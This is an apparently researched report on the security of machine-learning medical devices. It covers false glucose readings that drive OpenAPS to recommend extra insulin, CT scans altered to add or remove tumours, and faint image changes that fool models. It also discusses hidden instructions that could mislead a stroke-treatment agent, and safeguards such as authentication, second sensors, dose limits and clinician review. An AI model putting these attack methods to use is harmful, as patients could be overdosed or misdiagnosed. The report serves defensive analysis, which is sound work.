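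Bird and colleagues simulated one adult eating a 60-gram meal, with three normal runs and three under attack. During the attacks, a phone app replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones for a set period. The average gap between the reported and true glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. OpenAPS then recommended more insulin, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run. The researchers plotted the extra insulin but gave no total, so the experiment doesn't show how badly the attack would have hurt a patient.

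Glucose sensors normally shut off when readings look abnormal or change too fast, but this one kept running, even when the attack lapsed for a moment and the reported value suddenly dropped back to the true one. A check on average accuracy might also have missed the attack, because the average error of 18.8% was just under 20%, the loosest limit the researchers cite for glucose sensors.

The rig had no physical insulin pump, and OpenAPS isn't a learned component, so the result is evidence about false data injection and doesn't show whether a neural network would perform better or worse. The researchers reported the flaw to the sensor's manufacturer.

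### Proving where a reading came from

A device can authenticate its inputs by checking that they came from the right source and haven't been changed since. The sensor and the controller share a secret key, which the sensor uses to calculate a short code from each reading. The controller repeats the calculation, and if someone altered the reading on the way, the codes won't match. The code should also cover a counter or the time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine reading and send it again later.

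Authentication is a strong defence against someone who interferes with a wireless link or a cloud server, but a much weaker one against someone who tampers with the reading before the sensor calculates its authentication code. In the test rig, the attack overrode the true value without the sensor's software detecting it. If a sensor accepts a false value and signs it, the controller receives a false reading with a valid code. The manufacturer therefore also has to control which phones and apps can send commands to the sensor.

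A valid authentication code doesn't show that a reading is correct. Bird and colleagues describe a recall of glucose sensors that came from one production line and gave falsely low readings. There were reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. No attacker was involved, and authentication would have accepted all of those readings.

### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor could reveal that the first is faulty or has been tampered with. In *Lower plasma insulin levels during overnight closed-loop in school children*, a 2019 trial of overnight insulin delivery, the children wore one sensor that controlled the pump and another, of a different brand, that the control loop didn't use. The second sensor collected independent data for the researchers and wasn't meant to protect the children, but the trial shows that people can wear two sensors, at least for a night.

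Two good sensors will still disagree sometimes, so the device needs a threshold. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, and each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL and doesn't depend on the other's. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then

√(12² + 12²) ≈ 17 mg/dL

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sensors will differ by more than 50 mg/dL in about 0.3% of comparisons. With a comparison every five minutes, or 288 a day, an alarm set at 50 would sound falsely about once a day. An alarm set at 30 would sound falsely about 22 times a day, and most people would soon switch it off. (Real errors persist from one reading to the next, so false alarms would come in clusters.)

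An attacker could avoid the alarm at 50 by adding slightly less than 50 to every reading from one sensor. A controller that aims for 120 would then bring the patient's true glucose down to about 70, the bottom of the usual target range, and hold it there. This is unpleasant and carries some risk, but is far better than an overdose that lets glucose keep falling.

Calculating doses from the lower reading could make the device safer. Someone who controlled only one sensor could then withhold insulin but couldn't easily cause an overdose. Too little insulin can also kill, through a build-up of acids called ketoacidosis, but this usually takes longer, so there is more time for an alarm to work.

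All of this depends on the sensors being independent. Two sensors from the same maker may share a flaw, and if both send their readings through the same phone, an attacker who controls the phone can change both. A finger-prick meter that the patient reads directly is a cheap alternative, but the patient can't use it while asleep.

### Does the reading make sense?

A device without a second sensor can still check whether a reading is plausible. The simplest checks reject values outside a possible range and changes faster than the human body can produce. An attacker can get around both by raising the readings slowly.

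A better check compares the glucose readings with the levels expected from the patient's insulin and food. If the device has delivered 2 units that should have lowered glucose by 100 mg/dL, and the readings keep climbing, something is wrong. But the cause could be a blocked tube, an illness or a meal the patient forgot to announce, so the device shouldn't treat the mismatch as proof of an attack. Whatever the cause, it should stop adding insulin automatically and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test.

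Meal announcements make this check much more useful, because a steep rise in glucose without an announced meal is suspicious. Developers of fully closed-loop systems want to remove the announcements because people find counting carbohydrates hard. Without them, the device has to treat an unexplained rise as a probable meal.

In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a system in which a neural network detects meals and delivers insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and about one in six of its detections was false, even though nobody was trying to fool it. An attacker who could imitate the rise in glucose after a meal would probably get a system like this to deliver insulin for food the patient hadn't eaten.

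### A conventional controller as backup

If a learned controller starts to behave strangely, a conventional one could take over. The University of Virginia's neural-network controllers are a good test of this idea because the university trained them to imitate a conventional algorithm.

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the first trial, in which 15 adults used the network and the conventional algorithm for 20 hours each in a hotel. The network needed a sixth as much computation as the algorithm. A later system, AIDANET, uses a network small enough to run on existing pump hardware. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a trial in which six adults used AIDANET for a week. In a larger trial, 34 people used it for five days in a hotel and seven at home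 (Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*).

The table gives the network's result first in each pair. "In range" means between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Participants | Compared with | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The conventional algorithm | 86.1% and 87.5% | 1.9% and 1.8% |
| 6 | Usual care | 66.4% and 63.3% | 1.6% and 0.9% |
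| 34 | Usual hybrid system | Significantly better | Non-inferior |

In the largest trial, average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL with AIDANET and 177.9 with the participants' usual systems, and mealtime doses fell from four a day to none. These results are encouraging for ordinary use, but the trials were small and short, and none involved an attack. A further trial with 40 people was due to finish in July 2026, according to PlainTrial, but no results seem to be public yet.

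AIDANET followed the original algorithm closely. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that 99% of the network's small automatic doses in the six-person trial were within 0.0317 units of what the original would have given. For a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that is a difference of at most about 1.6 mg/dL. The network and the original didn't differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

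This is less reassuring about attacks. With a dose every five minutes, about three a day could fall outside that margin, and the 99% figure doesn't limit how far outside they fall. The comparison also used readings from ordinary life, whereas an attacker would look for unusual readings on which the network and the original disagree.

A manufacturer could run both the network and the original controller and deliver the smaller dose whenever they disagree by more than a set amount. Because the two normally agree closely, that amount could be small without causing many false alarms. But the main reason to use the network is that it fits in a pump that may not have the computing power for the original. In that case, the original would have to run on the patient's phone, which an attacker may be able to reach, or the pump would need a simpler backup.

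Switching to a simpler backup controller worsens glucose control only modestly. In a randomised trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, patients' glucose was in range 74.4% of the time with model predictive control (MPC) and 63.7% with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. A patient who spent an occasional night on PID after a false alarm would lose little time in range.

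The University of Virginia also hopes that these networks will learn from the person wearing them. If they did, tests before sale of how well a network matched the original would be little guide to the version running a year later, and the manufacturer would have to keep comparing the network with the original.

A backup controller protects the patient only from errors that are specific to the network. If the sensor reports 300 when the true level is 120, both controllers will order too much insulin, as OpenAPS did on the test rig. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety module with the same weakness to a learned controller. The module adjusts each dose the network chooses, and the system eliminated severe low glucose in simulation. But the adjustment depends on the current glucose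 reading and its trend, so an attacker who falsified the readings would cause errors in both the network's dose and the module's adjustment.

### How large a dose should the model be allowed to order?

A hard limit is a rule outside the model that the model can't override. It is useful because it works even against attacks nobody has thought of, but it is hard to decide where to set it.

Suppose again that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. A patient at 120 who needs no insulin can receive only

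(120 − 70) / 50 = 1 unit

before reaching 70. If the same patient's glucose is really 300, returning it to 120 takes

(300 − 120) / 50 = 3.6 units

The table shows what happens under three possible limits when the sensor reports 300 and the model orders 3.6 units.

| Most insulin allowed | Final glucose if the true level is 300 | Final glucose if the true level is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 250 | 70 |
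| 2 units | 200 | 20 |
| 3.6 units | 120 | Below zero on paper |

Real bodies don't follow this arithmetic exactly, partly because the liver releases stored glucose when the level falls. But 20 mg/dL is life-threatening, so only the one-unit limit stops the attack, and it leaves a patient who really is at 300 without most of their treatment. No limit in between solves the problem, because the device gets the same reading whether the patient is really at 300 or not.

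The limit also has to apply to all the insulin still active in the body. If it applied only to each dose, a device limited to 1 unit every five minutes could deliver 12 units in an hour. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, so when low glucose becomes obvious, much of the harm may still be to come.

The solution is to make the limit depend on an independent check. The device could deliver up to 1 unit based on one sensor, and more only after a second sensor or a finger-prick test confirms the high reading. A patient who is actually at 300 gets 1 unit immediately and the other 2.6 after confirmation. If someone falsifies the reading of a patient at 120, the second measurement shows 120 and the device does not deliver the rest.

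This arrangement would probably pass the test that the previous section's insulin system failed. The sleeping patient would receive 1 unit of insulin instead of 4, and their glucose would fall to about 70. If it fell further, an alarm from the second sensor could wake them to eat some sugar.

Meals are harder to safeguard because they require large doses. In Bird and colleagues' simulation, a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate needed about 6 units, well above any safe limit for an unneeded dose. In a hybrid system, the patient can authorise the larger dose by announcing the meal, provided an attacker can't forge the announcement through the phone. A fully closed-loop system gets no announcement, so it needs a trustworthy second measurement more than a hybrid does. Even a second measurement can't prove that a real rise in glucose comes from food, so the device should probably deliver a large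 meal dose in stages.

### When is clinician review a real check?

Manufacturers often list a doctor's review as a safeguard. How well it works depends on what the attacker has altered and whether the doctor checks the model's output or mostly agrees with it.

Some attacks deceive the doctor too. In *CT-GAN*, a 2019 study, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used software to add realistic lung cancers to CT scans or remove real ones. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and called 94% of the scans with a removed tumour healthy. After they were warned that some scans were fake, the figures were still 60% and 87%. The test was small, and the software is now old. A reviewer who sees only the altered scan can't be expected to know what the original showed, so the protection has to come from authenticating or repeating the scan.

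A doctor's review should work better against alterations that fool the model but are too faint for a person to notice, because the doctor still sees the right evidence. But the model's answer may influence how the doctor reads the image.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this influence in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with the help of what they said was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A wrong grade isn't always a missed cancer, so the likely harm is smaller than these figures suggest. But they are strong evidence that even experts follow a confident wrong answer more often than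 a safety case usually assumes.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills doctors need when a hospital switches off a suspect model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

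Doctors follow insulin advice readily too. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which physicians in Chinese hospitals adopted 98.9% of an AI system's dosing recommendations. That may have been the right decision nearly every time, because patients' glucose control was as good as with doses chosen by senior specialists, and there was no increase in dangerous lows. But the trial can't show that the physicians would have caught an attack. If 5% of the recommendations had been dangerous, physicians who rejected only 1.1% would have let through at least 78% of the dangerous ones:

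(5 − 1.1) / 5 = 78%

A doctor's review is an effective safeguard when the doctor can see evidence the attacker hasn't altered, forms an opinion before seeing the model's answer, and has time to stop the treatment. A radiologist who reads every scan before opening the AI result can meet these conditions, but a doctor who clicks "accept" on a list of recommended doses usually can't if the only evidence available is the glucose readings the model used.

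Having a person review every dose from a closed-loop insulin system isn't practical. At one minute per dose, checking 288 doses a day would take almost five hours per patient. A clinician who reads a monthly summary can notice poor control and change the settings, but can't stop an individual overdose, so a manufacturer shouldn't count this review as protection against an attack.

Hospitals can measure whether review works by planting wrong outputs among stored cases, where they can't affect anyone's treatment, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of similar ones. The test should run under normal workload, and the reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, because people look harder when they expect a trick.

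## For which clinical functions is a vulnerable model unsuitable?

A model that an attacker can fool is unsuitable for a clinical function if a wrong output could kill or permanently injure a patient and nothing in or around the device would prevent the harm. An AI agent that starts stroke treatment on its own is clearly unsuitable. A vulnerable model is acceptable in an FDA-approved wearable defibrillator because outsiders have little way to reach the model's input. Retinal screening without a physician is more contested but acceptable with safeguards, mainly because there is usually time to correct an error.

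### Five conditions

No regulator uses the following test, which combines ideas from the standards and reviews described earlier. It excludes a vulnerable model only if all five conditions hold:

- A wrong output can cause death or irreversible injury. Lesser harms matter too, but patients can recover from them, so a manufacturer can reasonably weigh them against the device's benefit.
- The harm comes before anyone can correct the error. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* applies a similar rule. It rates a wrong output as potentially fatal if the device treats or diagnoses patients in emergencies and an expert wouldn't have time to check it.
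- No independent check would catch the error. A check is independent only if the same attack can't deceive it, and it counts only if whoever catches the error can still act.
- An outsider can influence the model's input. An outsider here is anyone who isn't treating the patient, since staff who want to harm a patient can do so without fooling a model. Training data and software updates count too, because changing them can have the same effect.
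- No safe fallback exists. A fallback has to limit the harm even if nobody notices the error, as a fixed dose limit does.

Any one of these conditions would exclude too much by itself. A defibrillator is useful because it acts when a patient would otherwise die within minutes. If outside influence alone ruled out a model, hospitals would have to give up nearly every connected device with a learned component.

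Mercolli and colleagues use fault trees in which an "and" gate means that several things must go wrong together before a patient is harmed. They treat these gates as safety features, because preventing one of the causes prevents the harm. The five conditions work the same way, but one attack can meet several of them at once. If a glucose reading and a low-glucose alarm pass through the same phone, an attacker who controls the phone can falsify the reading and silence the alarm. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its safeguard would still work during the attack.

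Designers can change some of the conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | What a designer could change |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | Usually little, because the patient's illness sets the stakes |
| Too little time to correct the error | Give treatment in stages, or add a delay if the patient can afford one |
| No independent check | Add a second sensor, or a clinician who sees the original evidence |
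| Outside influence on the input | Keep the sensor and the model in one unit, with no way in from outside |
| No safe fallback | Add a hand-written limit, or continue ordinary care alongside the model |

Unlike the assumed-failure test described earlier, this test takes into account whether attackers can be kept out, because a model that no attacker can reach can cause harm only through its ordinary errors. But it is hard to prove that nobody can reach a model, and a new phone app can open a new route to it. A manufacturer that argues its model is unreachable should have to make that argument again whenever the device's connections change.

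The table applies the test to five functions, all of which could cause death or irreversible injury.

| Function | Too little time? | No independent check? | Outside influence? | No fallback? | A vulnerable model is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock decision in a wearable defibrillator | Yes | Yes, for a missed cardiac arrest | Very limited | Often | Acceptable as built |
| Ventilation or sedation control | Yes | Depends on staffing | Yes, if networked | Usually | Unsuitable if networked and not constantly supervised |
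| Surgical guidance | Yes | Depends on what staff can see | Yes | Usually | Unsuitable as the only evidence |
| Agent that starts stroke treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsuitable |
| Retinal screening without a physician | Rarely | Often, until the next exam | Yes | Partly | Acceptable with safeguards |

### Defibrillators

The FDA classifies automated external defibrillators as class III devices. They have traditionally used hand-written rules to decide whether a heart rhythm needs a shock. *Multi-layer perceptron neural network-based algorithm for automatic external defibrillator* (2025) reports that these rules perform poorly on borderline tracings, and describes a neural network trained on 56,000 short ECG segments as an alternative.

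At least one authorised device already uses a learned component for this decision. The Jewel is a defibrillator that patients wear as adhesive patches on the chest and side. Gullapalli (2025) reports that it received EU and UK certification in January 2024, and the FDA approved it in April 2025 for adults at risk of sudden cardiac arrest who can't have or don't want an implanted defibrillator.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes how the Jewel uses a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to classify each few-second segment of ECG as shockable or not. After a set number of shockable segments in a row, the device starts an alarm and continues its analysis. It then waits another eight seconds so that a patient who is awake can put off the shock by pressing a button. If the patient doesn't press it, the device delivers the shock, and it can give up to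 five in a row.

The model detected 99.5% of 203 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. In a trial of about 300 patients, nine received a shock they needed, and eight of those shocks worked. Unnecessary shocks occurred about once every 280 patient-months.

An attacker who caused an unnecessary shock could trigger a dangerous rhythm, but an awake patient would have a chance to prevent the shock. Hiding a real cardiac arrest would be worse, because the patient would be unconscious. Someone else might call an ambulance or fetch another defibrillator, but about half of cardiac arrests have no witness.

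The Jewel's main protection is that its ECG comes from electrodes on the patient's skin. An optional phone app shows the device's status over an encrypted Bluetooth link but can't control or program it. This makes an attack difficult but not impossible. The FDA's summary describes tests against interference from wireless equipment, radio-tag readers and railways, but none with deliberately altered heart signals. If a later version sent the ECG through a phone to a model in the cloud, it could meet all five conditions.

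The FDA required a follow-up study, citing the small trial, the rarity of dangerous rhythms and the use of machine learning. It suggested collecting at least 200 examples of these rhythms. The study should give a much better estimate of the model's ordinary errors, but it won't measure the model's resistance to attack.

### Ventilation, sedation and surgery

A fault in ventilation or sedation can cause brain damage or death within minutes. There seems to be no public record of an authorised device in which a machine learning component adjusts either treatment by itself, but manufacturers disclose so little about their models that one could exist.

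Whether such a controller would be acceptable depends on who is with the patient. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist could catch an error by watching a monitor that the attacker can't alter, and could then ventilate the patient by hand. At home, or on a ward where one nurse looks after several sedated patients, the same controller would be unsuitable if it took its readings from a network.

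The NuVasive Pulse System is an authorised device that monitors a patient's nerves during spinal surgery and informs the surgeon, who still decides what to do. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* rates a wrong output as potentially fatal and lists known flaws in the type of infrared camera the system uses. The paper found no security assessment in the manufacturer's public summary. But its analysis relies on a guess about what kind of model the system contains, so it is weak evidence about how easily an attacker could fool the system.

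A vulnerable model is unsuitable for monitoring nerves during surgery if the surgeon has no other evidence of how well they are working. A false all-clear is more dangerous than a false warning, which might only interrupt the operation. The surgeon can't see how well a nerve is working, and may continue until the damage is permanent. Staff may also have no earlier readings from the same patient that would make an odd result stand out. A vulnerable model can be acceptable if a specialist also watches the unprocessed nerve signals, provided the attacker can't alter those too.

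### An agent that starts stroke treatment

No authorised device seems to start clot-dissolving stroke treatment on its own, a function the FDA treats as high-risk in its 2026 discussion paper. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which don't use generative AI. According to Innolitics, an agent with a narrow, supervised function could be cleared in 2026. UpDoc, the insulin tool cleared in 2025, nearly fits this description because its language model operates around a fixed dosing protocol.

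An agent that orders clot-dissolving drugs for stroke patients would meet all five conditions. These drugs can cause fatal bleeding, particularly if a bleed caused the stroke, and staff can't remove them once the patient has received them. The agent would read scans, notes and perhaps referral letters, which could contain altered images or hidden instructions. A nurse or pharmacist might question the order, but probably not if the records they checked contained the same false information.

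The solution is to have the agent prepare the order and a physician approve it after looking at the original scan. This adds little delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, an alert brought treatment forward by 30 minutes. If the physician needed three minutes to check the scan and sign the order, treatment would still start 27 minutes sooner. The same solution wouldn't work for a defibrillator, because waiting for a physician would remove most of its benefit.

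Covington notes that the FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for agents but is asking whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. One test it is considering would check whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Applied strictly, this test would rule out an agent that starts treatment on its own.

### Retinal screening without a physician

Autonomous retinal screening is the hardest of these cases to judge. A missed diagnosis can lead to blindness, and no physician reads the image, but the systems are already in use and reach people who would otherwise go unscreened.

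The first such system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), received US authorisation in 2018 as a class II device. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes EyeArt as the second, and Innolitics' *K221183* (2022) records the clearance of AEYE Health's system. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explains that a primary care doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas to a cloud server. If the images are good enough, IDx-DR reports whether it has found more than mild diabetic retinopathy, but it doesn't choose or give any treatment.

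Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* restricts the exam to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes anyone who is pregnant, reports symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, or has any of several known eye diseases. These limits are an important safeguard because they should direct many of the patients most at risk from a delay to a specialist instead.

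A patient who tests negative with IDx-DR, diagnostic software for diabetic retinopathy, should return in a year. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reports that IDx-DR detected 87.4% of cases in a trial with 900 patients, so about 126 of every 1,000 people with the disease would receive a false negative even without an attack. For many of them, another exam could still find the disease in time. Some could lose sight during the year, especially if they already had advanced disease without symptoms, but how often this happens is uncertain.

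A second exam offers much less protection against a persistent attack. An attacker who controlled the server could hide the disease every year, and the patient would be falsely reassured each time. A person or a separate system therefore has to do at least some of the follow-up.

Input controls make an attack harder. IDx-DR accepts images from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021) lists a minimum field of view and resolution, a secure server and controls on data integrity. But a faint alteration could leave the format and image quality unchanged, and an attacker could still get in through the clinic's own computer. The Windows 7 flaw mentioned earlier may not apply to the US system, because the security review found it in a computer sold with a different camera, the NW200.

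The clinic could also have a specialist read a random 5% of the negative images. If an attacker altered 60 images, the chance that the specialist would see at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

Having people review a random sample of images would probably expose a large attack that made the model miss disease a person could still see. It would do little for one targeted patient, whose image would have only a 5% chance of review. Digital signatures from the camera would protect that patient better.

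### What would patients lose without it?

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, one of its officials said about half of people with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year. A later randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, offered one group an AI exam at their diabetes clinic and gave the other a referral and education. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group. Of the 25 with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64%) then saw an eye care provider.

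The participants were 8 to 21 years old, younger than the US indication for IDx-DR allows, so the result may not apply to adults. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US study with an average age of 55, in which 35.5% of patients attended follow-up after AI-assisted screening, compared with 12% without it. That study wasn't randomised and also involved human graders.

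A rough calculation shows how much the benefit depends on what patients would otherwise do. If everyone with the disease had the AI exam, the system detected 87.4% of them, and 64% of those saw a provider, then about 56% would reach one. In the youth trial, only 22% of the comparison group completed an exam. If attackers hid the disease in a share a of these patients, the advantage would disappear when

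0.56 × (1 − a) = 0.22

which gives a = 0.61. If half the patients would have seen an eye doctor anyway, a falls to 0.11. The figures come from different groups of people, so neither answer is precise. But they suggest that screening is most valuable for people who don't already see an eye doctor, and that it shouldn't replace visits for people who do.

### The case against exclusion

A learned component should be compared with the best alternative that doesn't use the model, which may be much better than no care at all. Supporters can argue that excluding learned components takes a proven benefit away from patients, and for retinal screening this is a good argument.

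One alternative to AI in retinal screening is to have people read the photographs. A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, compared giving patients immediate AI results with advising them only after human grading. Among 275 patients whom the AI had marked for referral, 51.5% of the immediate group attended, compared with 39.6% of the other group. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it suggests that speed itself has some value.

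The argument for using a vulnerable model is less certain for the Jewel. Its rate of unnecessary shocks, 0.357 per 100 patient-months, was close to the 0.372 in VEST, an earlier trial of a wearable defibrillator. Patients wore the Jewel for more than 21 hours a day on average, but this may be due more to the comfort of the patches than to the model. A rule-based detector in the same patches might keep most of the benefit, though there seems to be no published comparison. The argument is weakest for the stroke agent, where a physician's approval might add three minutes, and for insulin dosing, where conventional controllers already work well.

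Another objection is that conventional software and clinicians can also be deceived. The earlier glucose and CT experiments showed that false readings and convincing forgeries can deceive them, so the five conditions should apply to conventional software too.

The objection doesn't hold for faint alterations that fool only the model. A clinician who looks at the original image may still read it correctly, and an engineer can often work out in advance the worst thing a simple rule will do. An attacker would also have to deceive clinicians in many hospitals separately, while the same alteration can fool every identical copy of a model.

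Nobody has confirmed an attack that fooled a clinical model in use. This is a good reason not to withdraw retinal screening, whose benefits are already visible and whose errors usually leave time for correction. It is a much weaker reason to allow an autonomous stroke agent, because a function that isn't yet in use can't have a record of attacks. Continuing to require a physician's approval would be worthwhile even if no attack ever came, because the physician could catch some of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

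## Which device uses carry low or moderate risk?

A use carries low risk when a wrong output is at worst a nuisance, and moderate risk when a wrong output could delay or worsen treatment but someone with separate evidence would normally correct it in time. Wellness estimates and hearing-aid sound processing are low-risk uses, even if an attacker can fool the model. Ordering a radiologist's reading list, measuring structures on a scan and outlining organs for radiotherapy carry moderate risk. Image reconstruction can be riskier than any of these because the error is already in the image when a doctor first sees it.

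The ratings in the table assume that the attack has already succeeded.

| Use | US example | US class | If the output is wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness estimate | A wristband that reports sleep and pulse | Usually no device review | The owner misjudges a night's sleep | Low |
| Hearing-aid sound processing | Oticon More | II, exempt from 510(k) review | Speech is harder to follow | Low |
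| Image sorting | IRIS, for retinal photographs | II | Staff look for an image in the wrong place | Low, if someone still opens every image |
| Reading-list order | cmTriage, for mammograms | II | A radiologist reads the scan later | Moderate |
| Measurement | THINQ, for brain scans | II | A report gives the wrong volume | Moderate |
| Organ outlines | Contour ProtégéAI | II | Staff have to redraw an outline, or miss the error | Moderate |
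| Image reconstruction | TrueFidelity, for CT | II | A structure appears or disappears | Up to high |

Every regulated product in the table is in US class II, but so are stroke triage tools and the Control-IQ insulin software, so the class doesn't separate moderate-risk uses from high-consequence ones.

### Uses where a wrong output does little harm

Some hearing aids use a neural network to separate speech from background noise. Someone who played a specially designed sound nearby might make the network suppress speech instead, but the wearer would notice within seconds and could take the hearing aid out. Excessive loudness would be worse because it can damage hearing, so a fixed rule outside the network should cap the volume. US rules allow no more than 117 decibels for over-the-counter hearing aids. The network might also treat a fire alarm as noise, so a manufacturer could let sudden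 loud sounds bypass it.

Image sorting is harmless if it only decides where an image appears, but it can do harm if people treat the order as a judgement about what matters. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, notes that a physician may dismiss images that a system has classed as low priority. IRIS received authorisation in 2015 for storing, managing and displaying retinal images, but *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* lists loss of vision as the possible result of a wrong prediction. Listing that harm makes sense only if someone relies on the software to judge images as well as file them.

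Scheduling staff and predicting missed appointments are also low-risk uses. Automatic note-taking is less clearly low-risk. Drabiak points out that it can put a wrong word in the patient's record, and that the error can spread if another model learns from those records.

### Uses where someone can still correct the error

CureMetrix's cmTriage, cleared in 2019, flags suspicious mammograms so that radiologists can read them first. Under the FDA's definition, this type of device doesn't remove cases from the reading queue, and ordinary care continues alongside it. An attacker who fooled the model could therefore delay a reading but not prevent it.

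How much the delay matters depends on the disease. Suppose 400 screening mammograms are waiting and radiologists read 100 a day. A scan in a random position waits about two days on average, and one that an attacker pushes to the end waits four. Two extra days make little difference to most breast cancers, but two extra hours can be disastrous for a stroke patient. If new scans keep arriving and going ahead of the altered scan, it could wait much longer. A fixed rule that moves any scan to the front after, say, five days would prevent this without relying on the model.

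THINQ measures brain structures on MRI scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that THINQ's manufacturer compared its measurements with expert-labelled images and checked whether repeat scans gave similar results. A doctor looking at the same scan can notice a badly wrong measurement, but probably not a small error. Volume grows with the cube of width, so a 10% error in volume is only about a 3% error in width. For a round structure 15 mm across, that is about half a millimetre, which nobody could reliably see. Clinician review makes measurement a moderate-risk use only if the treatment decision doesn't depend on differences that small.

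Organ outlines are easier to check because staff see them drawn on the scan. Contour ProtégéAI, cleared in 2020, draws outlines that planners use to aim radiation at a tumour and away from healthy organs. Planners who correct the outlines before treatment can check them against the scan, which is independent evidence as long as it is genuine. The risk rises in adaptive radiotherapy, where staff may have to approve new outlines within minutes while the patient lies on the treatment table.

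### Image reconstruction as a warning

A scanner records measurements, and software calculates a picture from them. In the simplest description,

y = Ax

where x is the true image, y is the set of measurements and A represents what the scanner does. A fast MRI scan collects fewer measurements than the image has pixels. There are then patterns z that leave no trace in the data, because Az = 0 and so A(x + z) = Ax. The software receives the same measurements whether or not z is present. It can produce only one picture from them, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two true images, by at least half the size of z. A neural network fills in what the data don't show with whatever its training images make likely.

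Patterns that barely change the measurements create a different problem. Suppose the small lesion from the earlier example, which changed the image by a distance of 0.5, changes the measurements by only 0.005. A network that produces the correct image both with and without the lesion must amplify that difference 100 times. Anyone who can shift the measurements by 0.005 in the right direction can then add the lesion to the image or erase it. A network that amplifies less is more stable, but it may leave out a real lesion. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues describe this trade-off in *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025).

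In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and CT. Nearly invisible changes could cause severe artefacts, and small structures could blur or vanish. Some networks produced worse images when given more measurements.

Genzel, Macdonald and März were more optimistic in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Their networks withstood deliberate attacks about as well as a conventional method, and adding noise to the training data helped. Instability therefore varies a lot between networks, and a hospital can't assume that every commercial product is unstable. But neither a network nor a conventional method can recover a pattern that left no trace in the data.

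GE's TrueFidelity, a neural network that reconstructs CT images, received 510(k) clearance in 2019. An attacker would probably need access to the scanner's raw data, which fewer people can reach than the image archive. But the consequences could be worse, because the radiologist, any diagnostic model and a second reader would all rely on the same false image. The best check is to keep the raw data and compare the network's image with a conventional reconstruction. This works less well if the hospital has lowered the radiation dose because the network can handle noisy data. The conventional image may be too grainy to show a faint lesion.

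Ordinary software faults cause errors at this stage too. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* describes a recall of 828 CT systems over software problems, including image artefacts and wrong orientation labels that could lead to misdiagnosis. "Poor quality image" was the most common problem in its adverse event data, with 421 reports. The data don't show how many of those images came from a learned component.

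### Few reports of harm

Lin and colleagues examined 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. They list all 691 as class II, which is odd for the three with premarket approval, because that route is normally for class III.

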